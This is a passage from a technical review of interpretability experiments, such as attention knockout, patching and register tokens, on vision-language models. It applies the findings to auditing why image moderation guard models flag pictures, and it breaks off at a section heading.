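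Basu and colleagues had suggested that the model might summarize the picture in the last row of image tokens. Neo and colleagues ruled out this route by blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image, which changed none of the answers in any window. In LLaVA-Phi-3, with a sliding window of ten layers, hiding the object from the answer position again had its strongest effect in the middle-to-late layers.

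### Blocking every later position

In May 2026, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig published a wider version of the test in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They blocked every position after the picture from attending to the object's tokens, so information could not pass directly from those tokens to the answer or to the prompt's text. One figure caption describes the block differently, but the method section and the appendix agree on this version. They used 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO pictures and gave the models two tasks, listing the objects in the image and giving the coordinates of a box around one of them.

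In LLaVA-1.5, this block reduced performance most in the early-to-middle layers, while blocking in later layers left it largely intact. This result can be reconciled with that of Neo and colleagues because the two blocks interrupt different steps. For example, the prompt's words might take up information about a cup in layers 8 to 14, and the answer position might later attend to both those words and the cup itself. Hiding the cup from only the answer position in layers 8 to 14 would then have no effect, because that position can get the information afterwards. Hiding the cup from the words as well would keep the information out of the text. By the later layers, the words already contain the information, so hiding the image tokens from them no longer helps to remove it.

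This can't be the whole explanation. The wide block includes the narrow one, so on the same task it should do at least as much harm in layers 15 to 24. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked four layers at a time, compared with ten in the earlier study, and in their own runs blocking groups of layers had more effect than blocking single layers. Their steepest losses were also in the box coordinates. In the appendix, where they blocked single layers and groups of six, they describe object naming as largely stable wherever they placed the block. A moderation verdict is more like naming an object than drawing a box, so an auditor should be cautious about assuming that this layer profile applies to moderation.

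The labels also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied the output of single attention heads from a run with the object into a run without it. The heads that restored the answer clustered around layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5, for both naming and boxes. That range starts just before the window where Neo and colleagues found their largest effect, and partly overlaps it.

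Even with the wide block, image tokens below the cup or to its right can take up some of its content and pass it on.

### Whether a region matches a set of tokens

These tests all assume that information about the cup is in the tokens of the patches that show the cup. This is doubtful because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. LLaVA-1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match whole images to captions. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP's patch features tend to indicate the central object even at locations that don't show it. In a picture of a bird, the features predicted "bird" at every location.

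Encoders also move information to specific patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that large encoders produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors, mostly in uninformative background patches. A classifier given just one of these tokens, usually called register tokens, identified the image much better than one given an ordinary patch token. The encoder seems to use these patches to store information about the whole image, replacing information about the patch itself. If LLaVA-1.5 stores "cup" in a patch of blank wall, blocking the cup's own patches will leave that information available.

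*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in LLaVA-1.5. Typically three to five tokens per image had very long vectors, and they received about seven times as much attention as the rest during generation. A simple classifier predicted the object's category from CLIP's register tokens with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 51.2% from the same encoder's ordinary tokens. It identified which quarter of the picture the object was in with only 31% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. Models did well on questions about the overall scene with only these tokens as visual input, while removing them helped on questions about local detail.

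Kang and colleagues found earlier that masking visual sinks hardly affects the answers, but their result may not apply to tokens inherited from the encoder. They identified sinks by activity in dimensions where the language model's own sinks stand out. Luo and colleagues show that the inherited tokens stand out in different dimensions, so the two groups need not be the same.

The replacement experiments suggest that register tokens are not an important store of information about an object, at least for small objects. Replacing them did almost no harm in Neo and colleagues' tests, and in those of Schaumlöffel and colleagues, naming accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose slightly, from 58.1% to 59.5%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the model could still get the answer from the object's tokens. The evidence is stronger from the test in which Neo and colleagues replaced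 the tokens of the object and two rings around it. The model failed 92% of the open questions even though any register tokens further away remained in place, so those tokens usually did not contain enough information to name the object.

For larger objects, the match seems looser. The objects in the other study covered about 8% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens on average. Replacing the object's tokens and two rings of tokens around them reduced naming accuracy to 10.6%, or 18% of its original level, and adding the second ring made almost no difference. The remaining accuracy may come from content that the encoder spread across the picture, or from guessing. When the researchers erased the object from the picture itself, the models still listed it 27% to 45% of the time.

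A moderation question such as "does this picture show violence?" may be closer to the scene-level questions that register tokens can answer by themselves than to a local question such as "is there a knife on the table?" An auditor could therefore get a clear result from blocking a small symbol in the corner of a meme, but a misleading null result from blocking a crowd that fills the frame. To test for this, the auditor can block the region and the register tokens together, and then the register tokens alone. If only the joint block changes the verdict, the register tokens probably held a usable copy of the region's information.

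### What a buffer fixes

Some of the cup's content ends up just outside its outline, because an outline rarely follows patch edges and the encoder mixes neighbouring patches. Blocking a buffer of patches around the cup helps cover this content. In the knockout table, adding one ring of patches lowered performance from 0.82 to 0.67, and a second ring lowered it no further. Blocking too few patches can hide the model's dependence on the object altogether. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced only the inner tokens of each object and left a one-token rim, naming accuracy in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 fell by less than three points.

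But a buffer also removes parts of the image outside the object. Of the 33.4 tokens in Neo and colleagues' one-ring set, almost 21 lay outside the object. For the worshippers in the earlier example, one ring would enlarge the 36 patches in the detailed tile to 64, and two rings to 100, which might take in part of the printed caption. The verdict could then change because part of the caption was removed.

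Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, measured this kind of side effect in Qwen2.5-VL, a newer vision-language model. They asked the model for the spatial relation between two objects, such as whether one was to the left of the other. Replacing the tokens of one object lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 94.8%, slightly more than replacing the same number of random tokens did. When they also replaced a ring of tokens around the object, accuracy fell to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the random control. The extra loss came from the surroundings, which the model evidently used for this task. An auditor who needs a buffer around a region should therefore also block the ring on its own. If that changes the verdict, blocking the ring and the region together can't show that the classifier relies on the region.

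A buffer around the object's patches does not cover register tokens far from the object, or the shrunken copy of the image that some models append. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested InternVL-3.5, a newer model that uses such a copy, by replacing the object's tokens in one version of the image at a time. Naming accuracy fell by 9.5 points when they replaced the tokens in the shrunken copy and by 6.6 points when they replaced those in the detailed tiles. It fell by 50 points when they replaced both. A test of Llama Guard 4 that blocks the region in only one version could therefore badly understate the model's reliance on that region.

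### Results on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and has a simpler design than most current models. Several groups have repeated parts of these experiments on later models, though none of the models in the table is a guard model. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two successors to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, and asked about objects in sequences of video frames.

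| Finding in LLaVA-1.5 | Later models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an object's tokens spoils its identification | InternVL-3.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision | Holds |
| Replacing register tokens does little harm | InternVL-3.5, 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision | Holds: no harm, or about as much as random tokens |
| Hiding the object from the answer position does most harm in middle-to-late layers | LLaVA-NeXT | Holds weakly: other layers matter almost as much |
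| Hiding the object from all later positions does most harm in early-to-middle layers | InternVL-3.5, Qwen2.5-VL | The largest losses come in middle or later layers |

The replacement result has held up best. In the image-trained LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters, replacing an average of 354 object tokens cut accuracy on open questions to 18%, while replacing 500 random tokens left it at 94%. The evidence from the 34-billion-parameter version is less convincing. Replacing just 13 register tokens or 100 random tokens reduced its accuracy on open questions to about 55%, so something other than the loss of the object was disrupting the model.

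The result of comparing object with non-object tokens did not hold in LLaVA-NeXT. When *CircuitProbe* hid the object from the model's answer position in all layers, accuracy fell by 29 points in the image-trained version and 32 in the video-trained one. Hiding everything except the object lowered accuracy by 99 and 97 points. The paper concludes that the model needs the wider context before it can use the object. But it describes the hidden tokens as "all tokens except the object". If those include the question and the start token, the model would fail regardless of what it needed from the picture.

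Liu and colleagues applied the wide block to Qwen2.5-VL and found that box accuracy fell most when they applied it in layers 16 to 23. Blocking the object in all layers did more harm than blocking the same number of random tokens as a control.

Regions may match tokens more closely in models without a separate vision encoder, where the language model receives each patch almost directly. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tried to reconstruct pictures of documents from the image tokens alone. The reconstruction recovered the five-character access code on 21 of 24 pages from the tokens of Gemma 4, which has no such encoder, and on none from those of Qwen3-VL, which has one. In models without an encoder, patches can mix only inside the language model, where a knockout can block the mixing.

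## Image content that reaches the answer through the question

In Neo and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-1.5 could often name an object even when its answer position could not attend to that object in the image. This may be because the question, which follows the image in the prompt, had already picked up information about the object. Several groups have blocked this route through the question separately from the direct route from image to answer. In most of their tests, the route through the question mattered much more.

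### Separate blocks for the question and the last position

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two later LLaVA models. Their main results come from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, a public collection of questions about photographs, with 570 to 1,000 questions of each type. Three types ask for a choice between two attributes ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"), two categories of object or two spatial relations. The other three ask what two objects have in common, whether either of two things is present, and where in the picture an object is.

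The researchers analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. They left out GQA's simplest yes/no questions, such as "Is the apple red?", which are probably the closest in form to a moderation question. They blocked attention over a window of nine layers, moved the window through the model, and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer to each question. A fall from 0.9 to 0.63 counts as 30%, though the answer would stay the same.

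| Positions blocked | Content hidden from them | Fall in the answer's probability | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | Image | Negligible, or slight when the question asks where an object is | – |
| Last position | Question | Up to about 30% on attribute choices | Middle layers |
| Question | Image | About 60% on average | Layers 0–4 |
| Question | Image | About 21% on average for four types, less for the other two | Around layer 10 |

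The order of these effects suggests that the question's tokens take up image content in the lower layers and pass it to the last position in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues found the same order on two further datasets, whose questions require outside knowledge. This is useful for moderation because recognising a hateful meme often takes knowledge that isn't in the picture.

The null result for the direct route is less conclusive than it looks, because a nine-layer window leaves 31 layers in which the last position can still attend to the image. The researchers also tried windows of one to 15 layers on the attribute questions and again found no important effect, but they did not block the direct route in all layers at once. Neo and colleagues blocked it in all layers and found a clear effect. However, their windows of about ten layers also had an effect, so window size can't explain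 the whole difference between the two studies.

Differences between the tasks may explain more of it. "What is on the seat?" requires the name of an object that appears nowhere in the prompt, while in half of the GQA question types the correct answer is printed as one of two options. A model can then mark the right option while it processes the question. This explanation doesn't fit every question type, because the question about what two objects have in common doesn't contain its answer either, and the direct route had no clear effect there. A guard model's prompt normally lists the categories the model can report, so it resembles the questions with printed options more closely.

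### From the whole picture to the relevant objects

GQA provides a bounding box for each object that a question mentions. Zhang and colleagues used these boxes to separate the image tokens that show the relevant objects from the rest, then blocked the question from attending to each group in turn. In the lowest layers, blocking the other tokens hurt performance more than blocking the relevant objects, but around layer 10 the reverse was true. The researchers infer that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and later receive details of the relevant objects.

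The evidence for the later step is stronger. The patches outside the boxes usually outnumber those inside, and the experiment has no random set of equal size for comparison. The early drop may therefore partly reflect how many tokens were blocked and how much attention weight shifted elsewhere. This is less of a concern around layer 10, where blocking the patches inside the boxes does more harm even though there are usually fewer of them. The early drop was also much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. In the LLaVA model built on Llama 3, the two drops merged into one, and a sequence appeared only when objects and surroundings were blocked separately. Register tokens do not seem to be responsible, since leaving them out changed little.

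The researchers also looked at which words in the question received the image content. In questions offering a choice of attributes or categories, image content around layer 10 flowed mainly to the correct option and hardly at all to the wrong one. Hiding the correct option from the last position lowered the answer's probability, while hiding the wrong option raised it. In the spatial questions ("Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?"), the options come in the middle of the sentence, and most of the image content went to other words. Later words can draw on more of the sentence, so they may be better places to combine it with the image.

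Text evidence appears to take a different route from image evidence. When the researchers replaced the picture with a dense written description and ran LLaVA's original language model on it, the last position in the lower layers took information directly from the description. Blocking attention at a guard model's answer position might therefore detect reliance on a threatening message but miss reliance on a threatening picture.

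### How much the text retains

A one-word answer gives little idea of how much image content the text tokens hold. *What's in the Image?* measured this by giving InternVL2, a vision-language model with 76 billion parameters, the instruction "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions produced with and without knockout, and the researchers computed an F1 score from the overlap between the lists. GPT-4's lists vary somewhat, so even runs that the knockout barely affected scored only about 0.8.

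With the generated words blocked from the image in every layer, the descriptions still scored 0.4, half of that practical ceiling. They kept the main subject but lost or changed details. The description of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel mentioned only one pigeon and left out the bagel and the plastic spoon. Another description still had a black cat in a sink, but not the tap or the toothpaste. A third described a marine's white cap as black.

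The researchers then did the reverse, stopping the prompt's tokens from attending to the image while letting the generated tokens attend to it. The score fell to zero, and the model apologised that it could not see or describe images. They conclude that the model needs the compressed version of the image in the prompt's tokens. That is plausible, but the block also covered the last position of the prompt, which predicts the first token of the reply. The model therefore had to start its reply without access to the image, and once it had written "I'm sorry", the rest may have followed from that opening.

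Similarly, a guard model whose text positions receive nothing from the image may give the verdict it gives when no picture is present. An auditor who hides the whole image from the text and sees "unsafe" change to "safe" should therefore compare that result with the verdict on a blank picture. Hiding only the worshippers is less likely to cause this problem, because the text positions still receive information from the rest of the image.

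Another test in *What's in the Image?* shows which kinds of image content the prompt tokens retain. InternVL2 processed each picture with the instruction to describe it. The researchers then discarded the image tokens, kept the 60 or so prompt tokens, and asked new yes/no questions.

| Question about | Accuracy with the full image | Accuracy with the prompt's tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 83.5% | 73.5% |
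| Artwork | 86.9% | 72.5% |
| Celebrity | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| Printed text | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| Whether an object is present | 98.3% | 56.7% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Average of ten kinds | 84.8% | 61.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so little information remained about colours, printed text or which objects were present, while a fair amount remained about the scene and even a person's identity. The prompt's tokens had taken up this content before the model received the new questions, so they held what a general description needs. If a moderation prompt asks about hate symbols, its tokens might take up different content. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81.5%.

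Most of the transfer took place in about a quarter of the layers. When attention to the image was open only in layers 20 to 40, the descriptions scored between 0.75 and 0.81, whichever positions the researchers blocked in the other layers. They found the same trends in LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, but the important range covered about half of that model's layers.

### Relay tokens and the order of the prompt

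*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how content gets around a block at the answer position, using the question's content as an example. In the early layers, the punctuation at the end of the question and the instruction to answer yes or no attend to the question's words and copy some of their content. In a later layer, the answer position attends to this punctuation and instruction, which the paper calls relay tokens. Blocking the answer position from attending to the question's words leaves both steps intact.

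As in the earlier one-head example, image content can travel through any token that comes after the picture. In the GQA experiments, it travels through the words of the question. A path may also have more than two steps. For example, content from an image patch showing the worshippers could move to a word in the policy, then to the closing instruction, and then to the answer position. Each step needs a later layer than the one before, so a model with several dozen layers allows many steps.

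Text can relay image content only if it comes after the picture, so the order of the prompt matters. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model. They used 250 pairs of a picture and a yes/no question, with the question either before or after the picture. They then blocked the answer position from attending to one part of the prompt in all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

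| Hidden from the answer position | Question after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| Image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text of the same length as the question | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The model did not need the direct route from the image when the question came after the image. When the question came first, its words could not attend to the image, very little text was left to relay the image's content, and the direct route became important. This block covers every layer, whereas each nine-layer window left the other layers unblocked.

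The questions were hard, though. Without any block, the model scored 58.8% with the question last and 57.6% with the question first, so it had few correct answers to lose beyond those it would get by guessing. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be for a model that was usually right. The researchers ran the knockout only on this model. They compared the accuracy of five models under the two orders, and four did worse with the question first, but Gemma-3-27B did about equally well either way. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety builds on a smaller Gemma 3, so it may depend less on prompt order.

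The order of image and question also affects what the image tokens contain, because image tokens can attend to a question that comes before them. The researchers asked two different questions about one photograph of a living room and compared the resulting image tokens in the final layer. With the question last, the tokens were identical, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later text. With the question first, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.825. The change was spread over the whole picture rather than concentrated on the object asked about.

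Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral put policy text before the picture, so each image token may already combine what its patch shows with what the policy prohibits. If an auditor hides the worshippers' tokens and the verdict changes, the model may have lost part of its assessment of the worshippers as well as information about their appearance.

### Blocking whole pictures

The clearest comparison between the two routes comes from a test that puts the irrelevant content in separate pictures. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on multiple-choice questions that one picture could answer, with five irrelevant pictures added as distractors. The distractors lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 13.1 percentage points. Black images of the same size lowered it by only 2.4 points, so most of the loss came from what the distractors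 showed rather than from the longer prompt.

For the knockout, the researchers selected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors and wrongly with them. They counted a question as answered correctly only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the options. They then blocked different positions from attending to the distractors and counted how many of the errors this corrected.

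| Positions that can't attend to the distractors | Errors repaired, layers 9–17 | Errors repaired, all 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 3% | 3% |
| All text after the last picture, including the answer position | 47% | 57% |
| Every position outside the distractors | 56% | 76% |

Blocking the answer position alone repaired almost no errors, even in all layers. Blocking the text after the pictures as well repaired three quarters as many errors as the widest block. The model seems to process the distractors through the text in both cases, since the widest block also repaired 92% of the errors that the text block repaired when applied to layers 9 to 17. The text block's effect depended heavily on which layers it covered, with 19% of the errors repaired in layers 0 to 8 and 7% in layers 18 to 27.

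The 19-point difference between the text block and the widest block probably comes from other image tokens. The researchers shuffled the pictures, so the relevant one often came after some of the distractors, and its tokens could attend to them through connections the text block doesn't cover. Later patches within a single meme could also attend to earlier ones, so the model may have relied on the worshippers even if a text block leaves its verdict unchanged. The widest block left 24% of the errors in place. It kept all distractor content within the distractors' own tokens, so these errors must have another cause, such as the longer sequence or a side effect of the block.

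These figures measure repaired errors, whereas most of the other experiments measure lost answers. They are therefore especially relevant to an engineer who suspects that something harmless in the background caused a false "unsafe" label. If a guard model behaved like Qwen2.5-VL, blocking attention from the answer position to the background would usually leave the false label unchanged, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the background didn't cause it.

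In layers 9 to 17, the text block also made the model answer wrongly on 5% of the 4,118 questions it had answered correctly despite the distractors. Huynh and colleagues also tried a mask from earlier work that stops each image's tokens from attending to anything before that image. It corrected 10% of the errors but made 57% of the correct answers wrong. This may be because the mask also hides the start of the prompt, which contains the attention sink, and so disturbs the image tokens in ways unrelated to the distractors.

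### When the policy follows the picture

All of these experiments used general vision-language models, so applying their results to guard models is an inference. The GQA questions averaged only about 11 tokens, and those were enough to carry the image content that the answer depended on. LlavaGuard's policy is long and comes after the image, so it contains far more tokens that could pass image content to the answer. Blocking attention to the image from the answer position alone would leave all of these routes open, and the verdict could stay "unsafe" even though it depends entirely on the worshippers.

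The expected result differs between guard models because their prompts do.

| Guard model | Possible relays after the picture | Likely effect of blocking only the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | The whole policy, and the opening of the model's own output | Small, even if the verdict depends on the region |
| Llama Guard 4 | The user's message and the closing instruction | Probably small, especially with a long message |
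| Shieldstral | Any text that accompanies the picture, and a few formatting tokens | Larger, especially when a picture comes without text |

Shieldstral is the closest match to the Qwen3-VL runs with the question first, since it also receives its question before the picture and answers yes or no. For LlavaGuard, the auditor should stop all later text, as well as the answer position, from attending to the image region, and repeat this with a control region of the same size.

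The policy has separate entries for its categories, which allows a more specific test. If image content collects at the matching category, as it did at the correct option in the GQA questions, then hiding the worshippers from the entry on hate should lower the margin more than hiding them from the entry on weapons. The auditor would also have to include the text after the hate entry, because the content can collect later in the text, as it did in the spatial questions.

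The inference may not hold for every guard model and every picture. Fine-tuning on moderation examples may have strengthened the direct route, and many policy tokens may take up no image content, just as the wrong options took up very little. The size of the flagged region could matter too. InternVL2's text tokens retained the scene but not the bagel, so blocking attention to the image at the answer position may change a verdict about a small badge on someone's sleeve but not one about a crowd.

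## A route in use whose removal changes nothing

A model may use the direct route from the image to the answer position even when blocking that route has little effect, as it did in most of the experiments above. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by applying attention knockout and counterfactual patching to the same tasks. Counterfactual patching replaces some of a model's internal vectors with those from a run on a different picture, then checks whether the answer changes to match that picture. For object recognition, the two methods seem to contradict each other. Patching indicated that the model took its answer from the image tokens, yet the model did just as well when its answer position couldn't attend to them.

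### Tasks, pictures and prompts

The main results come from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. In the recognition task, the model names an object ("What is the person holding?"). In the relations task, it gives the position of one object relative to another, and in the localization task, it gives an object's position in the picture.

Each task has 400 synthetic pictures and a set of natural ones. The synthetic pictures show a coloured shape on a white background, above, below, left or right of the centre. The relations task adds a second shape in the middle. Salazar and colleagues paired these pictures so that the two in each pair differ only in what the question is about. For example, a red circle might become a red square in the same place.

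The natural sets contain 146 pictures for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localization. The recognition questions come from Neo and colleagues' study of LLaVA. For relations and localization, the researchers made the second picture of each pair by mirroring the first, which turns "left" into "right". For recognition, the second picture is a photograph of a different object that fits the same question.

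The main prompt format ends with "Answer with a single word", and the researchers score the model's answers by comparing only the logits of the valid answers. On the natural pictures, the model answered 97.9% of recognition questions, 85.1% of relation questions and 55.7% of localization questions correctly. Without the picture, accuracy fell to 9.6%, 26.4% and 22.7%, so the tasks require visual information.

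### Patching and knockout on the same tasks

Suppose photograph $x$ shows a person holding a cup, and photograph $\tilde x$ shows a person holding a banana. The researchers run the model on both and save the vectors from the banana run. They then run the cup photograph again, but replace the vectors at one group of positions (the image tokens, the words of the question, or the answer position) with those from the banana run. If the answer changes to "banana", the model was using information at those positions.

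Write $p_x$ and $p_{\tilde x}$ for the probability of "banana" in the unpatched cup and banana runs, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ for its probability after patching. The restoration score measures how far patching moves this probability from the first value towards the second:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_x}{p_{\tilde x}-p_x}$$

If "banana" has a probability of 0.02 for the cup photograph, 0.92 for the banana photograph and 0.47 after patching, the score is 0.5. Salazar and colleagues clip the score to the range 0 to 1 and use only pairs for which the model answers correctly on both pictures.

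They patched each layer separately, and also replaced the question's words in all layers at once. In the second version, the image tokens still show a cup, while the words carry whatever information they took up from the banana. If the model answers "cup", it followed the image tokens, and if it answers "banana", it followed the text. The table compares these results with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a knockout blocks one connection in every layer.

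| Task and pictures | Answers that follow the image tokens | Answer position can't read the image | Question can't read the image | Answer position can't read the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, synthetic | 2.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 8.6% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
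| Localization, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, natural | 10.1% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

In natural recognition, the answer followed the image tokens in 59 of 61 pairs. Patching the question's words had no effect at any single layer, while patching the image tokens still had an effect in deep layers. This suggests that the answer position gets the object's identity from the image tokens. But blocking that connection in all layers raised accuracy by 1.4 points, or two photographs out of 146. A researcher who ran only the knockout would probably have reported that the model doesn't use the direct route for recognition.

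The two methods agree on relations. Patching has its effect first at the image tokens, then at the question's words and finally at the answer position, which matches the order Zhang and colleagues found with knockout. Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered accuracy on natural pictures by 34.9 points, about 60% of the accuracy the model gains from having a picture.

The model uses the direct route to localize lone shapes and the text-mediated route to localize objects in photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the model must first find the relevant object in a cluttered scene. A route that researchers identify on simple test images may not be the one the model uses on real ones.

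### What the question's words already contain

Blocking this route does no harm, even if the model reads the object directly from the image tokens. One possible reason is that the question's words also contain the object's identity. To test this, the researchers gave the model an image of random noise, so the image tokens held no useful information, and replaced the vectors at the question's positions in every layer with those from a run on the real photograph.

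Qwen3-VL still named the object correctly in 81.9% of the natural pictures, and in 91.7% when the researchers used a plain black or white image instead of noise. It scored about 95% on natural relations and localization. So the answer position could use the text when the image showed nothing, even though it did not use the banana in the text when the image tokens showed a cup. The researchers describe the text-mediated route as a fallback.

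For synthetic localization in this test, accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was only 0.08. In 399 of 400 cases, the model's most probable word was "center", which wasn't one of the four valid answers. Among those four, the correct one always ranked highest. Comparing only "safe" and "unsafe" in a guard model could likewise hide that an intervention has made a third output more probable than either, so the top token is worth recording along with the verdict margin.

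The noise test shows that the text is enough for most answers. It doesn't prove that the text took over when the researchers blocked the direct route, because they never blocked both routes at once. They also left the prompt's special tokens alone in every test. These tokens mark the edges of the image and the start of the model's turn. The ones after the image can attend to it and pass its content to the answer position.

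Such a detour could explain why recognition accuracy stayed high during the knockout and also why the answer followed the image tokens during patching, since the special tokens would still be reading the original picture. In that case, the model may not have been using the direct route, in the strict sense, at all. Salazar and colleagues mention the special tokens only to explain why blocking the answer position from the question had so little effect. Patching the image tokens still worked in late layers, which leaves few layers for a detour. However, only blocking the question, the special tokens and the answer position together could rule it out.

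### How the prompt changes the route

The researchers also tried a format that lists the possible answers, such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle". Accuracy on recognition stayed about the same, but the route changed. Patching the question's words had done nothing before, but now it often switched the answer when done in the middle layers. Relations and localization kept their usual routes in both formats. Rewording the questions without listing answers did not change the dominant route for any task.

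This fits the earlier suggestion that printed answer options explain part of the disagreement between Neo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

Guard models usually get a list of categories too, so shortening or simplifying the policy to make a test easier could change the route being tested.

### Results on other models

The contrast in natural recognition is based only on results from Qwen3-VL-4B. Salazar and colleagues repeated the knockouts on InternVL3.5-4B and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but their tables for these models omit natural recognition. A LLaVA result would have been useful because Neo and colleagues, using the same kind of question, found a clear loss in that model when they hid the object from the answer position.

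On the synthetic shapes, InternVL3.5 behaves like Qwen3-VL. Patching shows no text-mediated route for recognition, and none of the three blocks lowers accuracy. For the larger Qwen3-VL models, the researchers report only patching results, in which the answer followed the image tokens in all 73 natural recognition pairs at 8 billion parameters and all 56 at 32 billion.

Patching and knockout give conflicting results for LLaVA-1.5. According to the appendix, patching gives the same result for recognition as in Qwen3-VL, with no sign of a text-mediated route. Yet blocking the question's attention to the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its score without any image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by half a point. From knockout alone, one would conclude that recognition requires the text-mediated route and that the direct route doesn't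 matter.

The two interventions leave the question's words in different states, which may explain this. After patching, the words contain the information they would normally take from a picture, but from the wrong picture. This still includes general information, such as the presence of a single coloured shape on a white background. After the knockout, the words contain no information from any picture, and the model may need the general information before it can pick out the shape. After a similar block, InternVL2 output an apology that it could not see images, which also suggests this. So the large drop may show only that the text has to contain some information from the image, not that the shape's identity travels through the text.

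The averages also hide some variation between datasets. Blocking the direct route in Qwen3-VL-4B lowered accuracy on natural relations by 1.5 points overall, but by 9.6 points on one of the five datasets. The same block raised InternVL3.5's accuracy on one localization dataset from 27.6% to 41.2%, so the direct route seems to have been reducing accuracy there.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) provides some independent evidence from nine vision-language models. It patches vectors at a chosen layer, using pairs such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers, while patching only the image tokens reproduced nearly the whole effect of patching the full sequence. This fits the recognition result but doesn't distinguish between the two routes, because text tokens can still take up the new content from the patched image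 tokens in the next layer and pass it on.

### Self-repair in text models

Researchers had already seen text-only models keep working after losing parts that seemed essential. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads that copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. When they replaced the three heads' outputs with averages from unrelated sentences, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally did little or no such copying, had taken over. The researchers called these backup heads and guessed that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

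McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After the replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

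Some self-repair needs no backup component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of a word when earlier heads have already copied it from the prompt. Removing the copying heads leaves less to suppress, so the suppression weakens automatically. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the "Mary and John" task. True backup heads instead attend less to a name while other heads are copying it, and more once those heads are removed.

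Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

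They also traced part of the repair to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. They roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They warn that other apparent repairs may also be side effects of putting the model into a state that no real input produces.

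Newer work suggests that some compensation is part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer just added, more strongly when the addition is larger. Weakening one layer would then also weaken the next layer's correction, which reduces the net effect. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

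Salazar and colleagues see their result as a stronger form of the same phenomenon, because Qwen3-VL keeps nearly all of its accuracy. But they measured only accuracy, whereas the text studies measured how later components changed their output after the damage. The Qwen3-VL result could therefore be plain redundancy, in which the model holds two copies of the object's identity and only one determines its answer in a normal run.

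Some of the apparent rerouting may also be renormalisation, because blocking the image tokens gives the question's words more weight. Value Zeroing would be a simple way to check this.

### What a knockout still shows

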